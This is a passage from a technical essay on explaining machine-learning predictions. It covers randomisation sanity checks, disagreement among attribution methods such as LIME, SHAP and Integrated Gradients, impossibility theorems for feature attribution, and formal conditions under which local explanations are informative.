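Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through random layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one only about 6 per cent of the time. So the parts of the image that excite the lower layers usually dominate the output even after the top layers are randomized.

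Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones. The network had not changed much, so its explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues also proved that, among pairs of maps that don't tend to vary in opposite directions, unrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM. Noisy methods, such as plain gradients, therefore score best on the test. They accept that an explanation should change when the network's behavior does, but conclude that the test can show only whether randomization has any effect on a map and cannot rank the methods that pass.

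I find this convincing as a criticism of rankings, but much less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that outlines whatever stands out will find regions that matter without using any information about the class. The lower layers also can't explain why a map for "cat" should look the same as a map for "dog" in an intact network.

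The noise result also shows that passing the test proves little. Someone could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the output as a map. Changing any weight would change the whole picture, so the method would pass even though the picture would explain nothing. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether the map would expose a network that relies on, say, a watermark.

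### Later results

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove features and rerun the model reliably passed the weight test on tabular wine data, on MNIST and on a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. This is unsurprising, since these methods use only the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested saliency methods on newer image networks (ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images). Randomizing layer weights changed the maps moderately or strongly for every method, but scrambling the input's pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly. A method can therefore respond to the weights and still be insensitive to changes in the input that should matter.

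Whether an explanation passes the randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images with a built-in explanation. After full randomization, the most important tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, so by that measure alone the explanation would seem to fail clearly. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost whatever they show. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and reports rank correlation and the HOG measure instead.

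### Dead salmon and better comparisons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. In the results, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict which emotional situations the photographs showed. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would succeed by chance.

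*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of random networks are the same kind of false discovery, and that methods that analyse a network's internal activity produce them too. It proposes that researchers compare every explanation with explicit alternative hypotheses about where it came from. These alternatives include a network with random weights, a network with a single random block, one trained on shuffled labels, and a partly trained copy of the network under study.

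Suppose a saliency map places 60 per cent of its importance on a bird that fills 20 per cent of the photograph. If maps from copies of the network with random weights place 58 per cent there, nearly all of the effect comes from the image and the architecture. With 20 such copies, the trained network's map must place a larger share on the bird than every other map to reach a *p*-value of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test takes little computation because none of the copies needs training.

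The paper itself calls this a low bar. Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation *e* as a simple model that should answer a stated set of questions about the network, and to report its average error:

*L*(*e*) = E[ *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*) ]

Here *q* is a question drawn from the set, and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would also report how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations do equally well. For the alarm that sounds when either sign is on, the explanations "always sound the alarm" and "*x₁* or *x₂*" both have zero error unless the questions include (0, 0).

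Comparison with random networks would not have revealed this ambiguity, because each explanation correctly describes the part of the real alarm's behavior that it covers. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or asking more questions until only one is left. This is hard to do for saliency maps, because most of them don't come with a statement of which questions a reader should be able to answer from their numbers.

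## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

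Nearly all of them (24) thought there was no point in comparing the numbers themselves, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked instead at whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods explain a loan refusal, with a plus for features that favour refusal:

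| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | debt (+) | debt (+) |
| 2 | income (−) | savings (−) |
| 3 | age (+) | age (−) |
| 4 | job (−) | income (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear in both lists, which is 3/4 here. Sign agreement counts only the shared features with the same sign (debt and income, so 2/4). Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position (debt and age, also 2/4), and signed rank agreement requires both (only debt, so 1/4). Two other measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user cares about: rank correlation, and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

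### How much do they disagree?

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their models was a small neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the two feature lists was negative for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, was higher, but it is a weak test here because two random choices of five features from seven would share 71 per cent on average.

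The methods disagreed more on text. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored outlined regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

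These models date from 2022 or earlier, but later work on images has found similar conflicts. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, by Somani and Prasad, compared the regions that Grad-CAM and LIME highlighted for ResNet-50. The overlap was often less than 0.4 of the regions' combined area. At exactly 0.4, two regions of equal size share 57 per cent of their area, which is partial agreement. On blood smears infected with malaria, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and a related method agreed about the centre of the parasite but disagreed about its edge, at least for one network. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the areas of agreement and disagreement were scattered specks.

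Choosing one best method is difficult because rankings can change with the network and the test. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight image networks, including several kinds of vision transformer. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to the transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best on most networks when the test used a box around the object, but a test with the object's exact outline showed that this was largely because the box test was too easy.

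### How people choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. People chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's reputation, such as the theory behind it or how recent its paper was. In another third, people said that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In about a quarter, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

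Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86 per cent of respondents, but that is only 12 of 14 people. Measuring the fit may not resolve the disagreements either, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that the measures also conflict on tabular data.

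### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Two methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose the output is 2*a* + 3*b*, and the input is *a* = 10 and *b* = 1. The gradient is (2, 3), which ranks *b* as more important. Gradient times input is (20, 3), which ranks *a* as more important. Both are correct, because raising *b* by 1 would increase the output more than raising *a* by 1, but *a* accounts for more of the current output.

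Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalised this. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear function *g* to the model *f* around the input *x*, by choosing the *g* that minimises

E[ *ℓ*(*f*, *g*, *x*, *ξ*) ]

Here *ξ* is a random alteration of the input, and the loss *ℓ* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered input. The methods differ only in the alterations and the loss:

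| Method | Altered inputs | What *g* has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | tiny random numbers added | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | larger random numbers added | slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with added noise) | larger random numbers added | outputs |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled down very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | whole input scaled by a random amount from 0 to 1 | slopes |
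| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | features switched on or off, with different weights | outputs |

SmoothGrad shows how this works. A linear function has the same slopes *w* everywhere, while the network's slopes vary. The *w* with the smallest average squared distance from the network's slopes is their mean:

argmin*_w* E‖∇*f*(*x* + *ξ*) − *w*‖² = E[∇*f*(*x* + *ξ*)]

SmoothGrad estimates that mean. Shrinking the noise to almost nothing gives the plain gradient. If we scale the input instead of adding noise, the same argument gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

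This also explains a pattern in Krishna's tabular results. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. When Han and colleagues explained a linear model of life expectancy, the methods that add noise recovered its weights, like the (2, 3) above, while the others recovered the weights multiplied by the input, like the (20, 3).

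Han and colleagues also proved a "no-free-lunch theorem". However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst error that any explanation of the same kind can achieve. The alarm min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*) at (1, 1) illustrates this. The gradient describes a flat function that always outputs 1, which is exactly right for small changes but wrong by 1 if both signs are off. The equally weighted fit, 0.25 + 0.5*z₁* + 0.5*z₂*, is wrong by 0.25 in all four on/off cases, and no linear function has a smaller worst error. But the proof works by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood that includes it, and the user may have no interest in that neighbourhood. For a linear model the smallest worst error is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out a linear explanation that fits everywhere.

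Tests of explanations also depend on a neighbourhood, the range of altered inputs on which they compare methods. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect on a neural network's output if the method is good. When they set the features to zero, the methods that scale inputs or switch features off did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher can therefore determine which method does best, perhaps without realising it, by choosing how to alter the inputs.

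For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights. This suits someone who wants to know the effect of a change, but someone who wants to know what each feature contributed to the output would prefer the contributions of 20 and 3. Han and colleagues have a stronger argument against switching continuous features on and off, which can hide a feature's effect. If a model outputs sin(π*x*) and the input is *x* = 1, setting *x* to 0 leaves the output at 0, although the output changes steeply between those two points.

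Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework at all, so it cannot explain why they disagree with other methods.

### Compared with what, and for which output?

The choice of baseline also changes the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey, gives the example of a model that outputs *x₁* × *x₂*, evaluated at (1, 1). Suppose *x₁* stands for a good income and *x₂* for a good credit record, and the lender approves a loan only if the applicant has both. Integrated Gradients splits the attribution equally between the two features if the baseline is an applicant with neither, but assigns all of it to the credit record if the baseline applicant already has the income.

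Choosing between independent and conditional filling changes the question again, because it changes what it means for a feature to be absent.

Methods can also disagree because they explain different outputs. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 3*x₁* + *x₂* and its score for "dog" is 3*x₁* − *x₂*, where *x₁* detects fur and *x₂* detects whiskers. At (1, 1), an explanation of the cat score gives 3 to fur and 1 to whiskers. An explanation of why the cat score is higher than the dog score gives 0 to fur and 2 to whiskers.

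Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct until someone has specified these choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. But even with such a report, a loan applicant who learns that the baseline was all zeros still doesn't know whether that was a sensible comparison.

### When a method disagrees with itself

Disagreement between methods is separate from instability within one method. Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to largely stop changing or far more samples than usual, so random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found. In everyday use, random sampling can add more disagreement.

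If LIME explains the alarm using ten random copies, with each sign equally likely to be on or off, about one run in 18 will include no copy with both signs off. Every output in that run is 1, so both coefficients are zero, whereas a run with all four cases equally represented gives 0.5 for each. The run without that case still fits its own ten copies perfectly. Han and colleagues point out that LIME's usual implementations don't test the fit on held-back copies, a check that could reveal the mistake. Using a hundred copies also helps, because the chance that none has both signs off is then negligible.

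More samples do not help when the explanation depends on how someone has encoded the input. A unit in a network's first layer computes *w*·*x* + *b*. If we add a constant *m* to every input and replace *b* with *b* − *w*·*m*, the unit's result stays the same:

*w*·(*x* + *m*) + *b* − *w*·*m* = *w*·*x* + *b*

Suppose a network's output rises by 0.01 per degree of temperature. At −5 °C, gradient times input gives temperature a contribution of −0.05. If an equivalent network takes the temperature in kelvin, the gradient and the rest of the network stay the same, but the contribution becomes 2.68.

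Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used this kind of shift to build the pair of digit classifiers in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients map even with a black baseline. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would have cancelled the effect. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of an image, didn't help methods that were already sensitive to the shift. People can also deliberately make a model's explanations look harmless.

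Even measurements of stability depend on the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two methods related to Grad-CAM, ranked the networks differently. The highlighted regions overlapped most for InceptionV3 with LayerCAM (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201), but most for DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++ (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap with both methods. A high overlap is not necessarily good, since a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would score 1, and fine-tuning may change what a network relies on.

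### Unreliable methods or unclear questions?

The methods may disagree because they are unreliable, or because they measure different things and users have not specified which one they want. The second explanation accounts for much of the disagreement among the eight methods that Han and colleagues studied. These methods give different results for 2*a* + 3*b* without any of them being wrong, and their disagreements about real networks roughly follow the pattern that the theory predicts. The data scientists were right not to compare the raw numbers, but they should not have expected the same top features either.

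Differences in the question being answered don't explain every problem with these methods. Converting an input from Celsius to kelvin can change an explanation even though the question stays the same, and Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for two different classes. Even a precise question may have no good linear answer, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that it may have no informative local answer without further assumptions about the model.

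Some questions, once stated, can be answered without an attribution. In the bankruptcy example, someone who wants to know whether the model would still refuse the loan without the bankruptcy can change that entry and run the model again. This is harder if the question involves many features or the changed record would be unrealistic.

Agreement between methods does not reliably show that their explanations are correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, without judging which method is correct. But gradients and occlusion agree about the alarm at (1, 1) even without such training. Both give each sign a score of zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the alarm would sound even if both signs were absent.

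Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what explanations are for before inventing more ways to produce them. In their survey of 617 papers, about 77 per cent proposed a new method and about 11 per cent formally defined a goal for explanations. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a small sample of answers. The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 24 had used feature attribution. Between them, they named 16 techniques. Eighteen of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because it had rigorous research behind it.

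Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, and that explanation research has no equivalent. Their survey gives the objection some support, since 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. However, 15 of the 34 also said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so the reported help is weak evidence that the explanations were right.

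## What can be proved about what an explanation reveals?

One way to judge an explanation is by what someone can conclude from it about the model beyond the prediction itself. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and sends the applicant the model's score with a list of attributions. The applicant may want to know whether slightly higher savings would have raised the score, or how the model treats people with similar records. Two teams have proved that the applicant often can't answer such questions from the explanation without also knowing that the model is fairly simple.

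### Reading attributions can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. Linearity, which Shapley's theorem calls additivity, means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

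Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The applicant looks at the attributions and answers yes or no to a question such as "Would slightly higher savings raise the score?" Sensitivity is the chance of a "yes" when the score would rise, and specificity is the chance of a "no" when it would not. Both are worst cases over the class of models, rather than averages over patients as in medicine. Sensitivity, for example, is the lowest chance of a "yes" for any model in the class whose score would rise.

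An applicant who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability *q* has a sensitivity of *q* and a specificity of 1 − *q*, which add up to 1. The theorem states that if the class of models is moderately rich, no way of reading the attributions does better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it far away until the attribution takes any value one likes. A model with a single feature is enough to show how. Suppose the applicant has savings of 5 (in thousands), and the baseline is a population whose savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Two models behave as follows:

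| Savings | Score in model A | Score in model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| between 4 and 6 | savings | 10 − savings |
| anything else | *c* | *c* |

Near the applicant, more savings raise the score in A and lower it in B. Both models give the applicant a score of 5, and both have an average score of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8*c*. By completeness, the attribution of savings in both is

5 − (1 + 0.8*c*) = 4 − 0.8*c*

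This is 2 when *c* is 2.5 and −4 when *c* is 10. Integrated Gradients uses a single baseline input. If that baseline is a person with no savings, the attribution is 5 − *c*, and the choice of *c* can again make it positive or negative.

An applicant who sees an attribution of 2 therefore can't tell A from B. If they then answer "yes" with probability *q*, model A limits the sensitivity to at most *q*, and model B limits the specificity to at most 1 − *q*. The argument extends to more features by using models that add up a separate function of each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute each feature's attribution from its own function alone, so one can set every attribution independently.

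The argument works only if the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, since otherwise *c* would have no effect, and if the class of models includes functions like A and B. Neural networks can represent these functions easily, with steep ramps joining the pieces, but linear models cannot. If the bank's model were linear and the average savings were 4, an attribution of 2 for someone with savings of 5 would mean that each extra thousand adds 2 to the score.

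The same construction shows that the attribution can't be used to answer other questions either. Replacing model B's middle piece with a constant score of 5 leaves the attribution at 2, although savings now make no difference near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to finding spurious features and to recourse, which is advice on what someone could change to get a better decision.

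This theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. The slope at 5 is 1 in model A and −1 in model B, so the gradient, a much simpler method than SHAP, answers the applicant's question where SHAP fails. Han and colleagues describe explanations as local fits. In their terms, SHAP and Integrated Gradients fit the model's behaviour at inputs far from the applicant, while the question is about inputs nearby.

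Kumar and colleagues' example had already shown that a positive Shapley value doesn't always mean that raising the feature would raise the score. The theorem shows that when the class of models is rich, no method can reliably draw that conclusion from the Shapley value.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the failure happens. Models A and B are artificial, and a bank's model may contain nothing like them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, where the accuracy of SHAP and Integrated Gradients was often close to that of guessing. The experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, although they cover only the models and questions the researchers chose.

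### Asking the model directly

People can often answer a precise question about nearby inputs by running the model on those inputs. To find out whether higher savings would help, the bank can try savings of 5.1, 5.2 and so on up to 6. That takes ten runs, which is usually less computation than a single Integrated Gradients explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concludes that such repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

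Random queries can also support a claim about a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the bank draws 299 applicants at random from those similar to this one, and the model refuses them all. If the model approved even 1 per cent of such applicants, the probability of 299 refusals in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the model refuses at least 99 per cent of applicants in that neighbourhood. The calculation is the same however complicated the model is.

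Direct querying also has limits. It requires access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have, and it can miss exceptions that fall between the queries. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten values for each of twelve features make a trillion inputs. The person querying also has to know which features to ask about, and many people turn to an attribution because they don't yet know that.

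### A definition of informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues, examines whether an explanation narrows down the model's possible predictions in any way, not whether it answers a particular question. The definition below comes from the version of 30 November 2026. An earlier version measured how well a class of functions could fit random labels.

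The recipient starts with some background knowledge, in the form of a class of functions *F* that includes the model *f*. It might be all decision trees with at most three levels. The recipient then learns the prediction for an input *x₀*, and after that the explanation. Each step leaves a smaller set of functions:

*F*_predict = { *g* in *F* : *g*(*x₀*) = *f*(*x₀*) }

*F*_explain = { *g* in *F*_predict : the explanation of *f* at *x₀* is also correct for *g* }

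On a random sample of other inputs, the functions in *F*_predict can produce some set of output patterns. If the functions in *F*_explain can produce all the same patterns, the explanation has ruled out nothing about those inputs. An explanation is **informative** if, with positive probability, it rules out at least one pattern on the sample.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. One that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no functions that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. Ruling out some functions is not enough either. A decision tree's outputs jump at its cuts and are constant in between, so its gradient is almost always zero. A gradient of zero at *x₀* rules out trees with a cut exactly through *x₀*. But one can move such a cut slightly without changing the tree's output for any input in the sample, so the recipient learns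 nothing about the tree's predictions.

### Straight lines and slightly wiggly ones

The importance of background knowledge is clearest for gradients. Suppose a model has one feature, its output at *x₀* = 5 is 10, and its gradient there is 2. If the recipient also knows that the model is linear, they can deduce that it is 2*x* and work out its output at any input, such as 16 at *x* = 8.

Suppose instead that the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable and always within 0.01 of some straight line. On a graph, such a model would look straight. But one of the functions that fits the explanation is

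*g*(*x*) = 25 − 3*x* + 0.001 sin(5000(*x* − 5))

Its output at 5 is 10, and its slope there is −3 + 0.001 × 5000 = 2, which matches the explanation. Yet the output falls by about 3 for each unit of *x*, so at 8 it is about 1, rather than the 16 that a constant slope of 2 would give. A wiggle too small to see can be steep enough to give the gradient any value.

The full proof applies the same idea to any function *g* that fits the prediction and any finite sample of inputs. With probability 1, none of the sampled inputs is exactly *x₀*, so some small region around *x₀* contains none of them. Changing *g* only inside that region can give it the required gradient at *x₀* without affecting its outputs on the sample. The explanation therefore cannot rule out any pattern of outputs on the sample.

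For these nearly straight functions, averaging solves the problem. With one feature, SmoothGrad's average slope differs from the slope of the underlying line by at most about 0.8 × 0.01/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.016 for *σ* = 0.5. The negative result is about the gradient at a single point and doesn't show that every local explanation of such a function must fail. But a recipient could interpret SmoothGrad's average as the slope of the underlying line only because they knew that the function was nearly straight.

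Limiting the steepness of the function is not enough to make gradients informative. The slope can stay within the limit and still change abruptly from one allowed value to another. What matters is how fast the gradient changes. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for functions that satisfy both a limit *α* on steepness and a limit *β* on the change in the gradient:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*f*(*y*)‖ ≤ *β*‖*x* − *y*‖

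Likewise, gradients are uninformative for the class of all polynomials, but informative if the recipient knows limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues found this pattern in three other kinds of explanation. They consider SHAP with independent filling. A counterfactual explanation here is an input whose prediction differs from that of *x₀*.

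| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with limited steepness | functions with limits on both steepness and change in gradient |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
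| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses inputs from all over the data. But except when it calculates the overall average output, SHAP keeps at least one feature of *x₀* when it fills in the missing ones. So the SHAP values depend only on that average and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with *x₀*. If every feature is continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no such input. A deep tree can therefore give any outputs on the sample without changing the SHAP values, by putting each sampled input in its own tiny box and adjusting its outputs elsewhere to restore the average.

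A shallow tree doesn't have this freedom. Suppose a tree has a single cut and one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At *x₀* = 0.2 its output is 0 and the SHAP value is −0.4, so its average output is 0.4. If its output at 0.9 is 1, it must output 1 for the top 40 per cent of inputs, which puts the cut at 0.6. Its output at 0.5 must therefore be 0, whereas the prediction at *x₀* alone would also have allowed 1. A tree with more cuts could output 1 at both 0.5 and 0.9 and still have an average of 0.4.

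SHAP explanations can be uninformative even for additive models, which seem ideal for SHAP. SHAP correctly gives each feature's contribution at *x₀* relative to its average contribution. But if each contribution comes from a tree of unlimited depth, it can change completely with the slightest change in the feature's value.

SHAP values can also be uninformative because of where the data lie. Günther and colleagues divided a square into a grid and considered functions that are constant on each cell. SHAP is informative about these functions when the data fill the square, but not when all the data lie on the diagonal, so that the two features are always equal, and the recipient already knows that the average output is zero. Independent filling then makes the explanation depend on off-diagonal inputs that never occur, so changing the outputs there can change the explanation without changing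 any real prediction.

A single counterfactual reveals the model's answer at only one other point. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with savings of 5 and tells them that the model would approve savings of 7. A complicated model could still refuse someone with 7.1. If the bank also guarantees that no smaller change would lead to approval, the applicant learns that the model refuses every input less than 2 away from theirs. Practical algorithms seldom give that guarantee, because they search for a close counterfactual without proving that none is closer.

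The bank could instead provide the score at the counterfactual and a limit on how fast the score can change with savings, which sometimes lets the recipient catch an error. If the score at 7 thousand is 0.3 above the cut-off and can change by at most 0.1 per thousand, the model must approve everyone with savings between 4 and 10 thousand. The applicant with 5 thousand was refused, so the bank's three statements would contradict each other. With a limit of 0.2 per thousand, approval is certain only between 5.5 and 8.5 thousand, which is consistent with the refusal.

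### Why a perfect anchor is an exception

An anchor covers a region of inputs but can still be uninformative about the model's decisions on a sample from that region. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95 per cent and 1,000 new applicants satisfy its rule. Any pattern of decisions for them is compatible with that precision, even one in which the model gives all 1,000 the opposite of the anchored prediction. A deep enough tree can produce the pattern by putting a tiny box around each exception. If the boxes together fill less than 5 per cent of the region, the tree can add exceptions elsewhere until the precision is exactly 95 per cent.

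When an anchor's precision is exactly 1, everyone in its region gets the same prediction, apart from a set of inputs with zero probability. The anchor therefore rules out every other pattern of predictions in that region, however complicated the tree. But the usual algorithm only estimates precision from altered copies of the input, and finding no exceptions among a few hundred copies does not prove that there are none.

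The logic-based explanations described earlier come with a proof, but they fix features at exact values. When incomes are continuous, the rule "every applicant with an income of exactly 30,512 is refused" covers almost nobody, and a deep decision tree can satisfy it by refusing applicants in a very narrow range of incomes, whatever it does elsewhere. To be informative about such a model, a rule must cover a range of values and have no exceptions.

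Two imperfect anchors can sometimes combine into a perfect one. Suppose savings are spread evenly, and the model approves half of the people with savings between 0 and 2 and a third of those with savings between 0 and 3. Both groups contain the same number of approvals, so the model must refuse everyone between 2 and 3. Except for overlapping anchors, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A thousand gradients of a differentiable function reveal no more than one gradient does, because we can alter the function in a tiny region around each of the thousand points.

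### How far do the results reach?

The definition is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who receives a 95 per cent anchor and then meets 1,000 randomly drawn applicants who satisfy the rule should expect the model to give about 950 of them the anchored prediction. Yet the anchor counts as uninformative for deep trees, because the sample is fixed first and a deep tree can then be found that fits the anchor but makes all 1,000 applicants exceptions. An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can therefore still help someone predict the model. Günther and colleagues mention replacing certainty with high probability as future work.

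SHAP values also reveal the model's average output, which equals its output for an applicant minus the sum of that applicant's SHAP values. For a yes/no model, this average is the share of people who get a "yes". It describes the whole population and reveals little about applicants similar to the one who received the explanation.

The results for SHAP and anchors also assume continuous data. Real tables contain many categorical features, such as occupation or home ownership, and two people often share exact values for these. If every feature is binary, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough sample can include them all. The argument about tiny boxes then fails, and SHAP values would usually rule out some patterns of outputs, if only by fixing the average.

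An explanation can be informative and still be of little use. It counts as informative even if it restricts the model's predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood of *x₀*, and the definition doesn't measure how much the recipient learns from it or whether they could work out what it tells them. Günther and colleagues say an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this isn't sufficient. They also limit their claims to tabular data and leave text and language models to later work.

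Whether an explanation is informative also depends on who receives it. A developer who has the model's weights already knows exactly which function the model computes, so *F* contains only that function and no explanation can narrow it further. By this definition, every explanation is uninformative to them, although it may save them a lot of computation. The theorems are more relevant to a loan applicant or a doctor, who sees the prediction and the explanation but cannot inspect or run the model. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

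The hardest objection to assess is that trained networks may be much smoother than the functions in the proofs. Training is not designed to produce a sharp change at the exact point being explained. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes a guaranteed upper limit on a network's steepness from its steepness on and near real data. The simplest upper limit multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, so four layers that can each stretch by a factor of 10 give a limit of 10,000. The steepness on and near real data can be far lower, but measuring it on a sample of inputs gives only a lower bound, since the network could be steeper somewhere between them.

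The sine wave in the example is artificial, but there is evidence that the gradients of ordinary networks also change quickly. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* that earlier researchers made explanations highlight arbitrary features by changing inputs imperceptibly. Smilkov and colleagues observed swings in gradients even without an attacker. No finite *β* can hold in networks whose slopes jump when a unit switches on or off, so these networks fall outside the class for which Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative.

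### What extra guarantee would help?

Since a gradient becomes informative once the recipient knows how fast it can change, a bank could report both. If the gradient's rate of change is at most *β*, then for any change *δ* in the input,

| *f*(*x₀* + *δ*) − *f*(*x₀*) − ∇*f*(*x₀*)·*δ* | ≤ (*β*/2)‖*δ*‖²

The left side is the error from assuming a constant slope, and the right side is the largest that error can be.

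Suppose the applicant's score is −0.4, the model approves scores above 0, and the score's slope with respect to savings is 0.2 per thousand. Assuming a constant slope, the applicant would need another 2,000 in savings. If *β* is 0.02, an extra *t* thousand gives a score between

−0.4 + 0.2*t* − 0.01*t*² and −0.4 + 0.2*t* + 0.01*t*²

The lower figure passes 0 at *t* = 2.25 and the upper one at *t* = 1.83. So the bank can promise that, with everything else unchanged, another 2,300 would be enough and another 1,800 would not. If *β* is above 0.05, the lower figure never reaches 0, so the bank can't name any increase that is guaranteed to be enough. For the wiggly function above, *β* is about 25,000. The bound then allows an error of 12,500 at a distance of 1, from which the recipient can correctly conclude that the gradient is useless there.

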